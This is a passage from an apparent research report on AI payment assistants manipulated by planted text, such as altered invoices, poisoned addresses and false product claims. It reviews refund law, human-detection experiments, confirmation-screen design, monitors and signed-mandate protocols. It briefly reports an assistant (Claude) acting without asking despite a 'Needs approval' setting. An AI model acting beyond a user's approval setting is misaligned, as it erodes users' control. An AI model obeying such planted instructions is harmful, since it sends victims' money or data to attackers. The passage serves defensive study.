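Of the three parts of the reform that could matter for planted transactions, the most definite is a full refund for consumers who pay because a fraudster posed as their bank, as long as they promptly tell the bank and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that the fraudster must have used a communication channel attributed to the bank. A false message inside a bank's assistant might qualify, but an altered invoice from a builder wouldn't. The Paypers notes that the refund right also excludes investment scams, romance scams and police impersonation.

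The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* also states that if a fraudster "initiates or changes a transaction", the transaction will count as unauthorised and the bank will be liable for the full amount. The woman could argue that the thief changed her transaction by replacing the account number. The bank could answer that he changed an invoice before any transaction existed, and that it received the same payment order she approved. Both readings are plausible, and courts would have to look at the final text rather than a press summary.

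According to a recital in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a bank that fails to carry out the required monitoring must fully refund a payment that resulted from fraud. The recital does not depend on whether the fraudster deceived a person or a machine, so it may be the best argument for a customer whose assistant was deceived. But recitals only explain the purpose of a law, whose duties are set out in its articles. Even proper monitoring might also miss a payment of a few hundred euros for real building work, because it may look normal.

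The reform may be less generous to customers than the Court's ruling in one respect. The Court has just ruled that, under current law, suspecting gross negligence doesn't entitle a bank to delay refunding an unauthorised payment. As The Paypers describes the reform, a bank could delay the refund if it had objective grounds for that suspicion.

UK rules come closest to covering the builder's £480. They provide for reimbursing victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a customer is deceived into making the bank transfer herself. Her approval of the payment therefore doesn't by itself defeat her claim.

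The outcome is less clear if the thief deceived her assistant. She could say that the altered invoice deceived her too, because she approved the payment believing the account was the builder's. It would be strange if she lost her protection because software read the invoice before she did. A bank might reply that the assistant made the mistake and that she should complain to the assistant's provider. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the UK regime applies only to payment service providers, so an AI company that isn't one would not have to share the cost. Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) lists an evaluation of the reimbursement scheme and a review of AI among recent UK developments, so the position could change.

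In all these systems, the outcome of a dispute would probably depend on the record of what the user saw. A log that contains only "approved, £480" helps the bank, while a copy of the screen could help the customer if it shows that the confirmation named her builder but did not display the account number.

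## How often people notice that something is wrong

Researchers can test the fourth premise of the argument for approval, that users compare each action with what they intended, by showing people harmful proposals and counting how many they accept. The result is the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful proposals that reviewers approve. It depends on how often people compare at all, and on how often a comparison reveals the problem:

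unsafe approval rate = 1 − P(compares) × P(spots the difference | compares).

In the hypothetical attack on 100,000 bank customers, the 50% chance that a customer would notice something wrong was an assumption. The most relevant evidence comes from online banking, where customers entered the payments themselves, and from assistants that did other kinds of work.

### Altered account numbers in online banking

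Some banks text customers a code for each online payment, along with the amount and the payee's account number. The customer approves the payment by copying the code into the bank's website. If malicious software on her computer has changed the account number, the message shows the false one, so she can catch the change by reading the message carefully and not enter the code. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, concluded that such methods protect against some attacks but not others.

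iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error* reports an experiment by AlZomai in which participants played customers of a simulated bank. When he changed five or more digits of the account number, the altered payment succeeded in 21% of cases. When he changed only one digit, it succeeded in 61%.

The lower figure is probably the better guide to bank transfers. A thief needs an account he controls, and because the bank assigns its number, it will rarely differ from the builder's by only one digit. The international account numbers used in Europe also contain check digits, so changing a single digit makes the number invalid. Still, a success rate of 21% would be worthwhile for a thief, and AlZomai's participants had a correct number to compare with, which the woman with the builder's bill did not.

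Customers who have the correct account number can still miss a false one if they check it against the wrong source. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the approval method they used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the false number on the page that asked for the code. Most participants didn't verify their payments at all. Many checked against the details on that page instead of the invoice, so they were comparing the false number with itself.

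A user of an assistant could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant's message and the bank's screen both show the stranger's account number, the match proves only that the assistant passed the number on correctly. In the case of the builder's bill, the invoice would show the same number too.

In tests at the Technical University of Berlin, Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch (*Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking*, 2017) found that a lower share of people, 28%, used the payment code without checking the amount or the account number. Most participants distrusted a phishing email, so general wariness of fraud doesn't seem to guarantee that people check a payment they have started themselves.

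### Look-alike cryptocurrency addresses

Near-identical account numbers are a much bigger problem in cryptocurrency, because anyone can generate new addresses until one resembles the address they want to imitate. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, each with 16 possible values. Matching eight of them takes about 16^8, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average, which a computer can do.

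*There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes an attack called address poisoning. Wallet software often abbreviates addresses, and many users recognise an address only by its beginning and end. A fraudster creates an address with the same beginning and end as one the victim deals with, then sends a transaction of little or no value so that the look-alike appears in the victim's history. The victim may later copy it from there and send money to the fraudster. An assistant that looks up a past payee in the same history could make the same mistake, and its user might approve the payment because the shortened address looks familiar.

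The size of the losses doesn't show how often people notice a false address. Someone who spots one doesn't send the money, so the public record of transactions contains only the failures to notice. The sums can be large. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) cites a $20 million scam attempt that the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance described in 2023.

### Manipulated assistants

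Li and colleagues' experiment on agent-mediated deception is the largest test covered here of whether people notice that an outsider has manipulated their assistant. They recruited 303 people through the research platform Prolific. Most were young, 89% had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails or comparing rides. The assistants ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers had arranged for something to go wrong in every task.

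Participants saw one of three warnings. Afterwards, they answered whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing:

| Warning | All participants | IT professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupted the task after suspicious output | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

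Far fewer people could correctly describe what had happened. The headline figure of 2.7% appears to apply only to the group that saw the notice at the start. For the group that saw the interrupting alert, the figure appears to be 17.2%.

The paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 people in its text but as 183, 60 and 60 in its table of results. The reported overall rate of 14.1% fits the sizes in the table, while those in the text would give 17.8%. Another table counts 85 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. The 14.1% and the group rates behind it are therefore probably shares of tasks, with 28% of people noticing something in at least one of their three tasks. The conclusion that most attacks went unnoticed still holds, but these inconsistencies make the differences between the warnings less certain.

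A more serious limitation is that every task participants did included an attack. Li and colleagues therefore couldn't subtract false alarms from correct detections, as Ghafouri did. Some people who saw an alert may have answered "unsure" because the alert made them doubtful, and might have said the same about a good answer.

The participants also judged an assistant's output, such as a letter, a recommendation or a medical report, and never had to approve a bank payment. Some problems were almost invisible, such as one oddly spelled word in a cover letter or an email that the assistant sent and then deleted. People would probably notice a bill for £4,800 instead of £480 more often than problems like these, but they might notice the stranger's account number on the builder's bill less often.

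The task closest to a purchase was the ride comparison, which showed an inflated price for a competitor. In that task, 7.9% of participants spotted the problem after seeing a notice at the start, and 15% did after an alert interrupted them. The alert helped much more with the cover letter, where the share rose from 6.3% to 40%, and with a web search, where it rose from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since rereading a letter is easier than verifying a fare. A real product would have to recognise suspicious output before it could show such an alert. Many participants who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert said they trusted assistants more afterwards.

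In the medical task, hidden text in a depression questionnaire led the assistant to report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed. Only 7.3% noticed, although participants rated this the most serious of the nine problems, at 4.33 out of 5. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise risky tasks but don't act more carefully. They may be right, but the ratings are weak evidence. In the example rating questionnaire they published, which is for the cover letter task, participants learned of the manipulation immediately before rating its severity. If the same was true in the medical task, the rating reflects how serious the problem seemed in hindsight, not how risky the task seemed while they were doing it.

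### Whether experts do worse

IT professionals noticed that something was wrong less often than other participants under all three warnings. In one programming task, the assistant recommended a malicious software package, and none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the assistant's work, which they are good at judging, and take the process that produced it for granted.

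The data hardly support this explanation, though it is plausible. The paper reports no significance test for the gap between professionals and others. With the notice at the start, the gap was 2.8 percentage points, and a rough calculation gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points, even if every task counts as an independent observation. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed that something was wrong significantly less often than those with less education (4.6% compared with 10.7%), but education isn't expertise in the task, and this was one of ten factors Li and colleagues tested.

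In Haupert and Gabert's experiment, by contrast, people with a technical background and those with experience of several approval methods were less likely to fall for the altered payment. Li and colleagues defined expertise by IT and coding skills, and left open whether their finding applies to experts in medicine or finance. It is therefore too early to conclude that accountants are worse than laypeople at checking invoices.

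Participants who began the experiment very confident that they could spot problems noticed 8.0% of them, about the same as the 8.9% noticed by less confident participants. People who distrusted the assistant's answer during a task noticed problems more often than those who trusted it (23% compared with 7%), but noticing something odd may have caused the distrust.

### Checking without finding the fault

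People who do check can still miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks and a coding assistant. In two tasks, the assistant's code contained an error that the supplied automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

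Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how they had done, but their confidence hardly changed.

One task involved adding up a customer's charges. The assistant's program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To fix such a defect by testing, a participant had to test something relevant to the task, choose a test that could expose the defect, recognise what the result meant and correct the code. For the 71 cases, the shares that passed each step were

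(40/71) × (35/40) × (30/35) × (26/30) = 26/71, or 37%.

Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways.

The first step was the hardest. Participants did some checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 the checking was generic, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the assistant to check its own code. Reading the name and amount on the builder's bill is also a generic check. It may well make the woman more confident without revealing the changed account number.

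In this experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Frequent use of AI assistants made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. The defects were ordinary programming errors rather than attacks, so an attacker who tailored errors to the victims might have fooled the advanced programmers more often.

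Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. Neither reliably distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed. Time was more informative, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A payment app could measure how long a user looks at a confirmation, but a quick approval might just mean that she recognised her usual electricity bill.

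### Watching an assistant use the web

Supervising an assistant while it works might give people more chances to notice a problem than checking the result at the end. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with 16 manipulative web page designs, such as boxes ticked in advance and false claims that an item is about to sell out. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI assistant that used a web browser, doing eight others. They could pause a recording, signal approval by letting it play, or signal disagreement by skipping the rest.

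Supervised tasks had better results for ten of the 16 designs, equal results for four and worse results for two. But this comparison gives too much credit to the supervisors, because Operator had already avoided 11 of the traps without help in an earlier part of the study. In the other five, it had stopped to ask the user, so these cases say more about human approval:

| Manipulative design | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
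|---|---|---|
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| A demand for unnecessary personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Pressure to register an account | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in an inconspicuous place | 20% | 33% |

On a simple average, people working alone noticed that something was wrong 33% of the time, and people supervising noticed 54% of the time. Supervision seems to help, although each percentage comes from only about 11 people, and nearly half of the traps still worked.

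Participants often avoided a trap without recognising it. If Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, they stopped the task, and Tang and colleagues counted this as a success. Refusing whenever something seems odd is a sensible way to protect an account, but it also blocks some legitimate purchases. The experiment included no harmless pages, so it could not measure how often participants would stop a task when nothing was wrong.

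Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising the assistant and 59% when working alone. Several said they had looked only at the item or browser tab the assistant had chosen. Thirteen had to guess why it made a choice, for example assuming it had picked the cheapest product. This suggests that people supervising an assistant look mainly at what it chose, and an outsider's text may already have influenced that choice.

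More encouragingly, participants almost always examined Operator's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as an order. So a confirmation request can get people's attention, at least in an hour-long session with a researcher present.

### What approval rates can show

A company that runs an assistant can easily count how often its users approve. If they approve 98% of proposals, it is tempting to conclude that they aren't reading them. But the approval rate mostly reflects how good the proposals are. Let h be the share of proposals that are harmful, s the share of harmless proposals that users approve, and u the unsafe approval rate. Then

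approval rate = (1 − h) × s + h × u.

As a made-up example, suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and users approve 98% of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate is 97.9% if users catch every harmful proposal and 98.0% if they catch none. Ordinary changes in users' tastes would hide a difference that small, so a company couldn't tell from the approval rate whether users were catching all the harmful proposals or none of them.

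A low approval rate wouldn't prove that users are careful either. They might refuse many proposals because the assistant keeps choosing the wrong shop. Estimating u requires knowing which proposals were harmful, which usually means running an experiment or investigating reported losses.

People also have good reasons to approve without much scrutiny. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to coding assistants. Participants' decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the assistant and where it was running. Someone who quickly lets an assistant edit a file in a test environment may refuse to let it read passwords. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

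An experiment by Yan comes closer to measuring u. In it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an assistant's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Participants explicitly approved most of these excessive actions. Because Yan knew which actions were excessive, this is much better evidence of poor supervision than any overall approval rate.

### Habituation

Users may also approve actions less carefully over time because of habituation, the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. Habituation may be one reason clinicians override so many prescribing alerts. A user who has approved 200 correct payments has learned that checking rarely changes anything.

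Two participants in a study by Li and colleagues described trusting AI assistants that the researchers had manipulated. A teacher said she had once thought AI output needed double or triple checking, but that this assistant had been fine. A student checked the first few results and trusted the rest once they matched.

Dissanayake and colleagues provide behavioural evidence, suggestive at most, that an obvious failure puts people on guard and that one success is enough to relax them. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the second group consisted of only six people, and participants did no better overall on silent defects that came after an obvious failure than on those that came before it (40% compared with 39%).

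Feedback might counteract habituation. In the same experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after learning how they had done. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Users of payment assistants rarely get feedback so quickly. After the woman approves the altered invoice, her app reports a successful payment, as it would if the builder had been paid. Until he complains, she has one more reason to believe that checking is unnecessary.

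These experiments each took place in a single session, so they can't show what happens after months of daily approvals.

### Real customers and real money

None of these experiments clearly put a bank customer's own money at risk. Haupert and Gabert came closest, studying real online banking customers who used their usual approval methods. AlZomai used a simulated bank, Tang and colleagues gave participants fictional personal details, and Li and colleagues set their tasks in simulated workspaces.

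Banks may have better evidence than academics. *Towards a Virtual Bank for Evaluating Security Aspects* (2016) noted that banks tested payment approval in closed environments and shared the results "rarely if ever". Academics published more, but their participants were often students, teachers and other researchers.

Real money could change the results in either direction. People might check more carefully when they could lose it. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and one of Tang and colleagues' participants didn't want an assistant to shop with her money at all. But people in an experiment have set time aside for the task, and they encounter attacks far more often than they would at home. Someone approving a payment on a phone while boarding a train may check less carefully than any of these participants.

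A bank could measure how often people notice a false payment request by occasionally sending one to volunteers and cancelling the payment if they approved it. The volunteers would have to consent beforehand, and people who know a test is coming may look more carefully than usual. If the tests were rare and spread over a year, that effect would probably fade.

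## Confirmation screens that help people decide

Designers can improve a confirmation screen by adding missing details, using plain language, checking the details against another source or asking at a better moment. In experiments, such changes have prevented some harmful approvals but far from all, and several slowed users down or led them to refuse legitimate requests more often.

### One request on four screens

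Suppose a user at a company asks its assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the assistant to copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed emails to this auditor, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break her rule that the auditor receive only totals.

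This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026). They call it a cumulative authorisation failure, in which a permitted step completes a forbidden task. To find out what a reviewer needs to see in such cases, they assigned each of 80 unpaid volunteers to one of four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions.

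| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

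The last screen quotes the user's restriction and shows the exact action next to the relevant history. A sentence above the buttons explains that approving would send the auditor an attachment the assistant built from raw invoice rows. The sentence doesn't label the request a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with her restriction. She can open the log entries that support the explanation.

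The longer screens helped people tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, rather than simply making them more suspicious. For reviewers of clinical actions, Ghafouri subtracted the share of legitimate cases refused from the share of harmful cases refused. The difference rose from 37 percentage points with the short description to 47, 55 and finally 62 as the screens got longer. Participants also answered 82% of questions about the requests correctly with the last screen, compared with 57% with the first.

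Most of the 31-point drop in unsafe approvals came from showing people more facts. The drop had reached 22.5 points before the last step, which only rearranged the facts. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, that step lowered the unsafe approval rate by an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The interval includes zero, so the rearrangement may have made no difference to approvals, though it probably saved time compared with the full log.

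The consequence statement did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

In this experiment, the consequence statements were correct. A real product would need software to produce them, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that can. It records every tool call and applies the restrictions on any data to the files made from it, so report.csv carries the restriction on the invoice rows. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 legitimate cases. It detected 86% of the cumulative violations when it had complete records, but only 64% when some were missing. In the cases it missed, a user would see nothing wrong on the screen.

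The monitor was most effective when it blocked actions without asking the user. With one of the two models tested, harmful actions took effect in 52 of 120 attacked runs. When the monitor blocked everything it flagged or couldn't assess, that number fell to 6, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. These tests used scripted attacks and small models, but they suggest that a person's attention is better reserved for cases that software can't decide.

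### The cost of careful reading

Half the requests in the four-screen study were harmful. In everyday use planted requests should be rare, so even a small rise in the share of legitimate requests refused affects many people. Suppose users receive 10,000 requests, of which 10 are planted, and behave as the participants did:

| Screen | Planted requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
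| Short description | About 5.5 of 10 | About 830 of 9,990 |
| Consequence statement | About 2.4 of 10 | About 1,415 of 9,990 |

The better screen prevents about three planted transactions, but users also refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and spend 47 more hours deciding. Only about one refusal in 190 would stop a planted request. Users would mostly find being cautious a nuisance, which would probably make them less cautious.

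Whether this is worthwhile depends on the amount at stake. Let q be the share of requests that are planted, a the drop in the unsafe approval rate, L the loss from a planted transaction, r the rise in the share of legitimate requests refused, C the cost of refusing one by mistake, and t the cost of the extra time per request. The longer screen pays for itself if

q × a × L > (1 − q) × r × C + t.

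If one request in 1,000 is planted and the user's time is worth £10 an hour, as in the study, a longer screen for £480 payments is worthwhile if a mistaken refusal costs less than about £1.70. For £10,000 payments, the limit is about £52. For a £20 grocery order, the extra reading time alone costs more than the screen saves, so it makes sense to use the longer screen only for large or unusual payments.

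The calculation is a rough guide, because people who rarely see an attack would probably approve more requests, both genuine and planted. They would then mistakenly refuse fewer than 1,415 genuine requests but approve more than 2.4 planted ones. The participants were volunteers from social media with no money at risk, and their tasks involved email, documents and procurement, not bank transfers. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

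### Putting a request into plain language

People who use cryptocurrency often have to approve data that looks like computer code. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, gave experienced users six simulated requests. One group saw a copy of the approval screen in MetaMask, a popular wallet. The other saw the same screen with a green, yellow or red risk label and a plain-language summary of details such as how much money a program could spend and until when.

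The most dangerous request was for unlimited approval, which lets another party's program spend all the tokens of one type that a user holds. With the ordinary screen, 36.5% of participants signed it, compared with 9.8% of those who saw the plain-language version. For a simulated phishing request, the share fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. (The paper's text attributes the second pair of figures to a different task, but its table of results gives them for the phishing request.)

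The number of participants is also somewhat uncertain. The paper gives it as 128, but the test on these results covers 103 people, and the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51. Even with groups that small, the drop for unlimited approval is hard to explain by chance. The 15-point drop for the phishing request is weaker evidence because its margin of error is about 16 points, by a rough calculation.

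Plain language made people more willing to approve some safe requests. The share who signed a routine login rose from 61.5% to 86.3%. In the four-screen study, the better screens slightly reduced legitimate approvals. Participants also found the plain-language version less mentally demanding, while those in the four-screen study found the longer screens more demanding. The difference makes sense because Qin and Duan explained something unreadable, whereas Hossain and colleagues added material to a message that was already short and simple. But only 51% of participants who saw the plain-language wallet screen signed a medium-risk token exchange, compared with 73% of those who didn't.

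Some of the benefit probably came from the red labels, which appeared on both high-risk requests. A red label is easy to justify for an unlimited approval, which is dangerous no matter who asks for it. A £480 transfer to an ordinary bank account isn't a dangerous type of request, so software that checked only the type might give the altered builder's invoice a green label. One participant said that a wrong explanation would be worse than none.

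### Faster checks and false confidence

An experiment on a different kind of task gives some support to that worry. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing assistant had answered questions correctly. One screen showed a long record of the assistant's steps. The other added a checklist of the task's requirements, with a green tick for each one the assistant had apparently met, along with the assistant's assumptions and links to the evidence.

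With the checklist, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy across all participants hardly changed, with 37 correct judgements out of 48 compared with 35. But participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, up from 3.6. There were few such cases, and the interval for this difference only just excludes zero.

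The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the assistant's own reasoning, so a requirement could get a tick when the assistant had wrongly reported meeting it. A checklist for the builder's bill might have a tick beside "correct account number" because the number matches the invoice. The woman would then have a reason not to look further.

A clearer screen doesn't always cause false confidence. In the four-screen study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the full log. But those statements were correct and came from a record of tool calls rather than the assistant's reasoning. Hossain and colleagues suggest a follow-up with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements, to test whether people would notice.

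### Checking the payee's name

The best source to check the builder's bill against is the bank that holds the receiving account, because it has a record of who owns it. UK banks began introducing this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and the euro area's equivalent is called verification of payee.

In both systems, the customer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares the name with its records. Before approving the transfer, the customer learns whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. If it nearly matches, she normally also sees the account holder's real name. She can still go ahead after a warning.

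| What the payment order contains | Likely result | What it means for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's name and his account | Match | She pays the right person |
| The builder's name and a stranger's account | No match | The warning may stop the theft |
| The stranger's name and his account | Match | She gets false reassurance |
| The builder's trading name and an account in his own name | Near match or no match | She gets a false alarm |

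An assistant makes the third case more likely. A customer who types the payee's name herself will usually type the name of the person she wants to pay, but an assistant may copy it from the invoice, where the thief can put the name that is on his account. The check is more useful if the name comes from the user's request or from her earlier payments to the builder.

The customer should also get the result of the name check directly from her bank. If the assistant passes it on in its own words, it might add an excuse from the invoice, such as a recent change in the company's name. False alarms are a problem too, because a customer who has paid several honest tradespeople despite warnings has learned that warnings don't mean much. Neither the four-screen study nor the wallet study included a name check, so neither shows how many people would stop at one. The check covers only bank transfers,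 so it wouldn't help with a card payment to a dishonest shop.

### Approval in the bank's own app

A bank can also send the prepared payment to its app on the customer's phone and wait for her to approve or reject it there. The app is a trusted display, so the assistant can't replace the bank's details with a false description. In the EU, dynamic linking also ties her approval to that amount and payee.

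This protection works only if the assistant can't approve payments in the bank's app. An assistant that runs on a remote computer can't press a button on the customer's phone, but one that can operate the phone might be able to open the app and approve a payment for her, unless the bank requires a fingerprint or face scan that only she can give. The customer would also have to refuse any request to approve a payment outside the bank's app, where a fake screen can appear.

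However, the bank doesn't know what the customer asked for. When she buys a water filter, the bank sees the shop and the total but not the refill plan that the assistant added to her cart. The assistant has her request, but an outsider may have influenced how it describes that request. One solution would be to save her original words before the assistant reads any outside text, and display them next to the bank's details. The last two screens in the four-screen study are based on the same idea, but the study didn't test it with bank transfers.

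The bank could help her check the account number, which her own words wouldn't confirm, by adding a fact from its records, such as that she has paid this builder before but never into this account. A pharmacy could do the same for the blood pressure tablets by putting the new delivery address at the top of the screen, next to the one it used for the previous dozen orders. Both facts come from records that the thief's text can't change, and both draw attention to the detail that differs from last time.

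### When to ask

Even a good confirmation loses its value if users see it too often. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), ChatGPT agent asked before making purchases and had a "Watch Mode" that paused it on sensitive websites if the user left the browser tab. OpenAI advised users to check each confirmation carefully and to give specific instructions instead of telling an assistant to take whatever action is needed on their emails.

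Assistants differed widely in how often they asked for approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. Four of them relied at least partly on frequent requests for approval, which can lead tired users to grant too much. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance.

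ChatGPT's agent mode was at the other extreme. The researchers found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail there without asking. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about purchases, but opening an inbox is enough to expose an assistant to planted text. Anthropic's Claude sometimes didn't ask even when the user had chosen the "Needs approval" setting. In one case, it created an email draft on the grounds that the user's request implied permission. An unsent draft does little harm, but users can't rely on a setting if the model decides when it applies.

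*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of confirmation questions as a mathematical problem. If an assistant gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A user who checks only at the end may have to search all ten steps for the first mistake, then wait while the assistant redoes everything from that point. Checking every step could take the user about as much work as doing the task herself.

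Their model estimates how long it takes to confirm a result, find a mistake and redo the work, and how likely a mistake is at each step. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the total time. In one example with five steps, the first two go right 70% of the time, the third 90% and the last two 85%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model places checkpoints after the second and third steps, and the assistant finishes the last two before the final check.

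Zhou and colleagues tested this approach with 48 people who supervised simulated assistants in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the checks along the way.

The method suits ordinary mistakes better than planted transactions. It assumes that people who check a step can tell whether it is right, which the woman with the builder's bill can't. It also counts only lost time, although a step that takes a second to check may transfer £480. An attacker who knew the schedule could try to place his change where a check was least likely to find it.

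An assistant can also reduce interruptions by asking the user to approve a whole plan once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes this design in its survey of approval methods. If the assistant writes the plan before reading any outside text, no outsider can have influenced it. But a plan to "pay the builder's invoice" can't include the account number, because the assistant hasn't opened the invoice yet. The user would still have to approve the payment once its details were known.

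### What a signed purchase proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives shops, wallets and payment companies a shared record of what a user authorised. It uses three digitally signed documents called mandates. The intent mandate contains the user's goal, such as a water filter for less than $40. The cart mandate contains the items, their prices and the shop's signature. The payment mandate authorises payment for that cart with a particular card or other method.

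These signatures don't show that the user wanted the purchase. If a false product description leads the assistant to put the wrong filter in the cart, all three signatures can still be valid, because none of the mandates records why the assistant chose that filter. *Whispers of Wealth* reports a small test in which planted text in a product description moved the attacker's product to the top of the assistant's ranking in all ten trials.

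Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran larger tests of three kinds of attack, again with planted text in product descriptions:

| What the attacker tried to change | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the assistant looked up | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| The items, prices or payee in the cart | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Which of the displayed products the assistant recommended | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

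In the third attack, the text contained a false claim, for example about whether a cheaper product was still available, but no instruction. A purchase resulting from that claim would still count as planted.

The three percentages don't show which attack is most dangerous. The first two come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample assistants, and the third from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The older model followed the false claims only 23.3% of the time. Louck and colleagues also improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, and in the first round those attacks succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time.

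How often the false claims worked depended heavily on the model. They worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41.1% of cases. They worked in 1.2% of cases on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which sometimes checked the product's availability with the shop instead of accepting the claim. No users reviewed the assistants' choices in these tests, so the figures measure how often an assistant would propose the wrong thing, not how often someone would lose money.

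Louck and colleagues propose a set of checks called A-VIP. To protect payment details, it gives the assistant a single-use code tied to the person who has logged in, so planted text can't make the assistant look up someone else's account. To protect the cart, A-VIP saves the shop's listing when the assistant sees it, then rejects any cart that contains an unlisted item, a changed price, a wrong total or a different payee. Ordinary software can make these comparisons without interpreting any text, and they caused no false alarms in the tests.

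These comparisons can't detect a steered choice, because the shop really did display the product at that price. They blocked none of 68 carts that resulted from successful attacks of this kind. A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm the choice if she hasn't set a budget and the product costs more than the cheapest one that meets her request. This rule caught all 68 carts. However, A-VIP also asked for confirmation unnecessarily in 16 of 24 legitimate cases in which the more expensive product was the right one. It didn't ask in the other eight because the user had set a budget.

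A budget saves the user from needless questions, but it also lets an attacker influence purchases within the limit. For example, a false description might lead the assistant to choose a $39 water filter over an equally good one for $34. Because the woman set a limit of $40, A-VIP would let the purchase through without an extra question. Without a limit, she would get the question, but the assistant might tell her that the cheaper filter is no longer available. To answer well, she would have to check for herself that it is still on sale. Louck and colleagues didn't test how people respond to such a question.

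## Giving the assistant only the access a task needs

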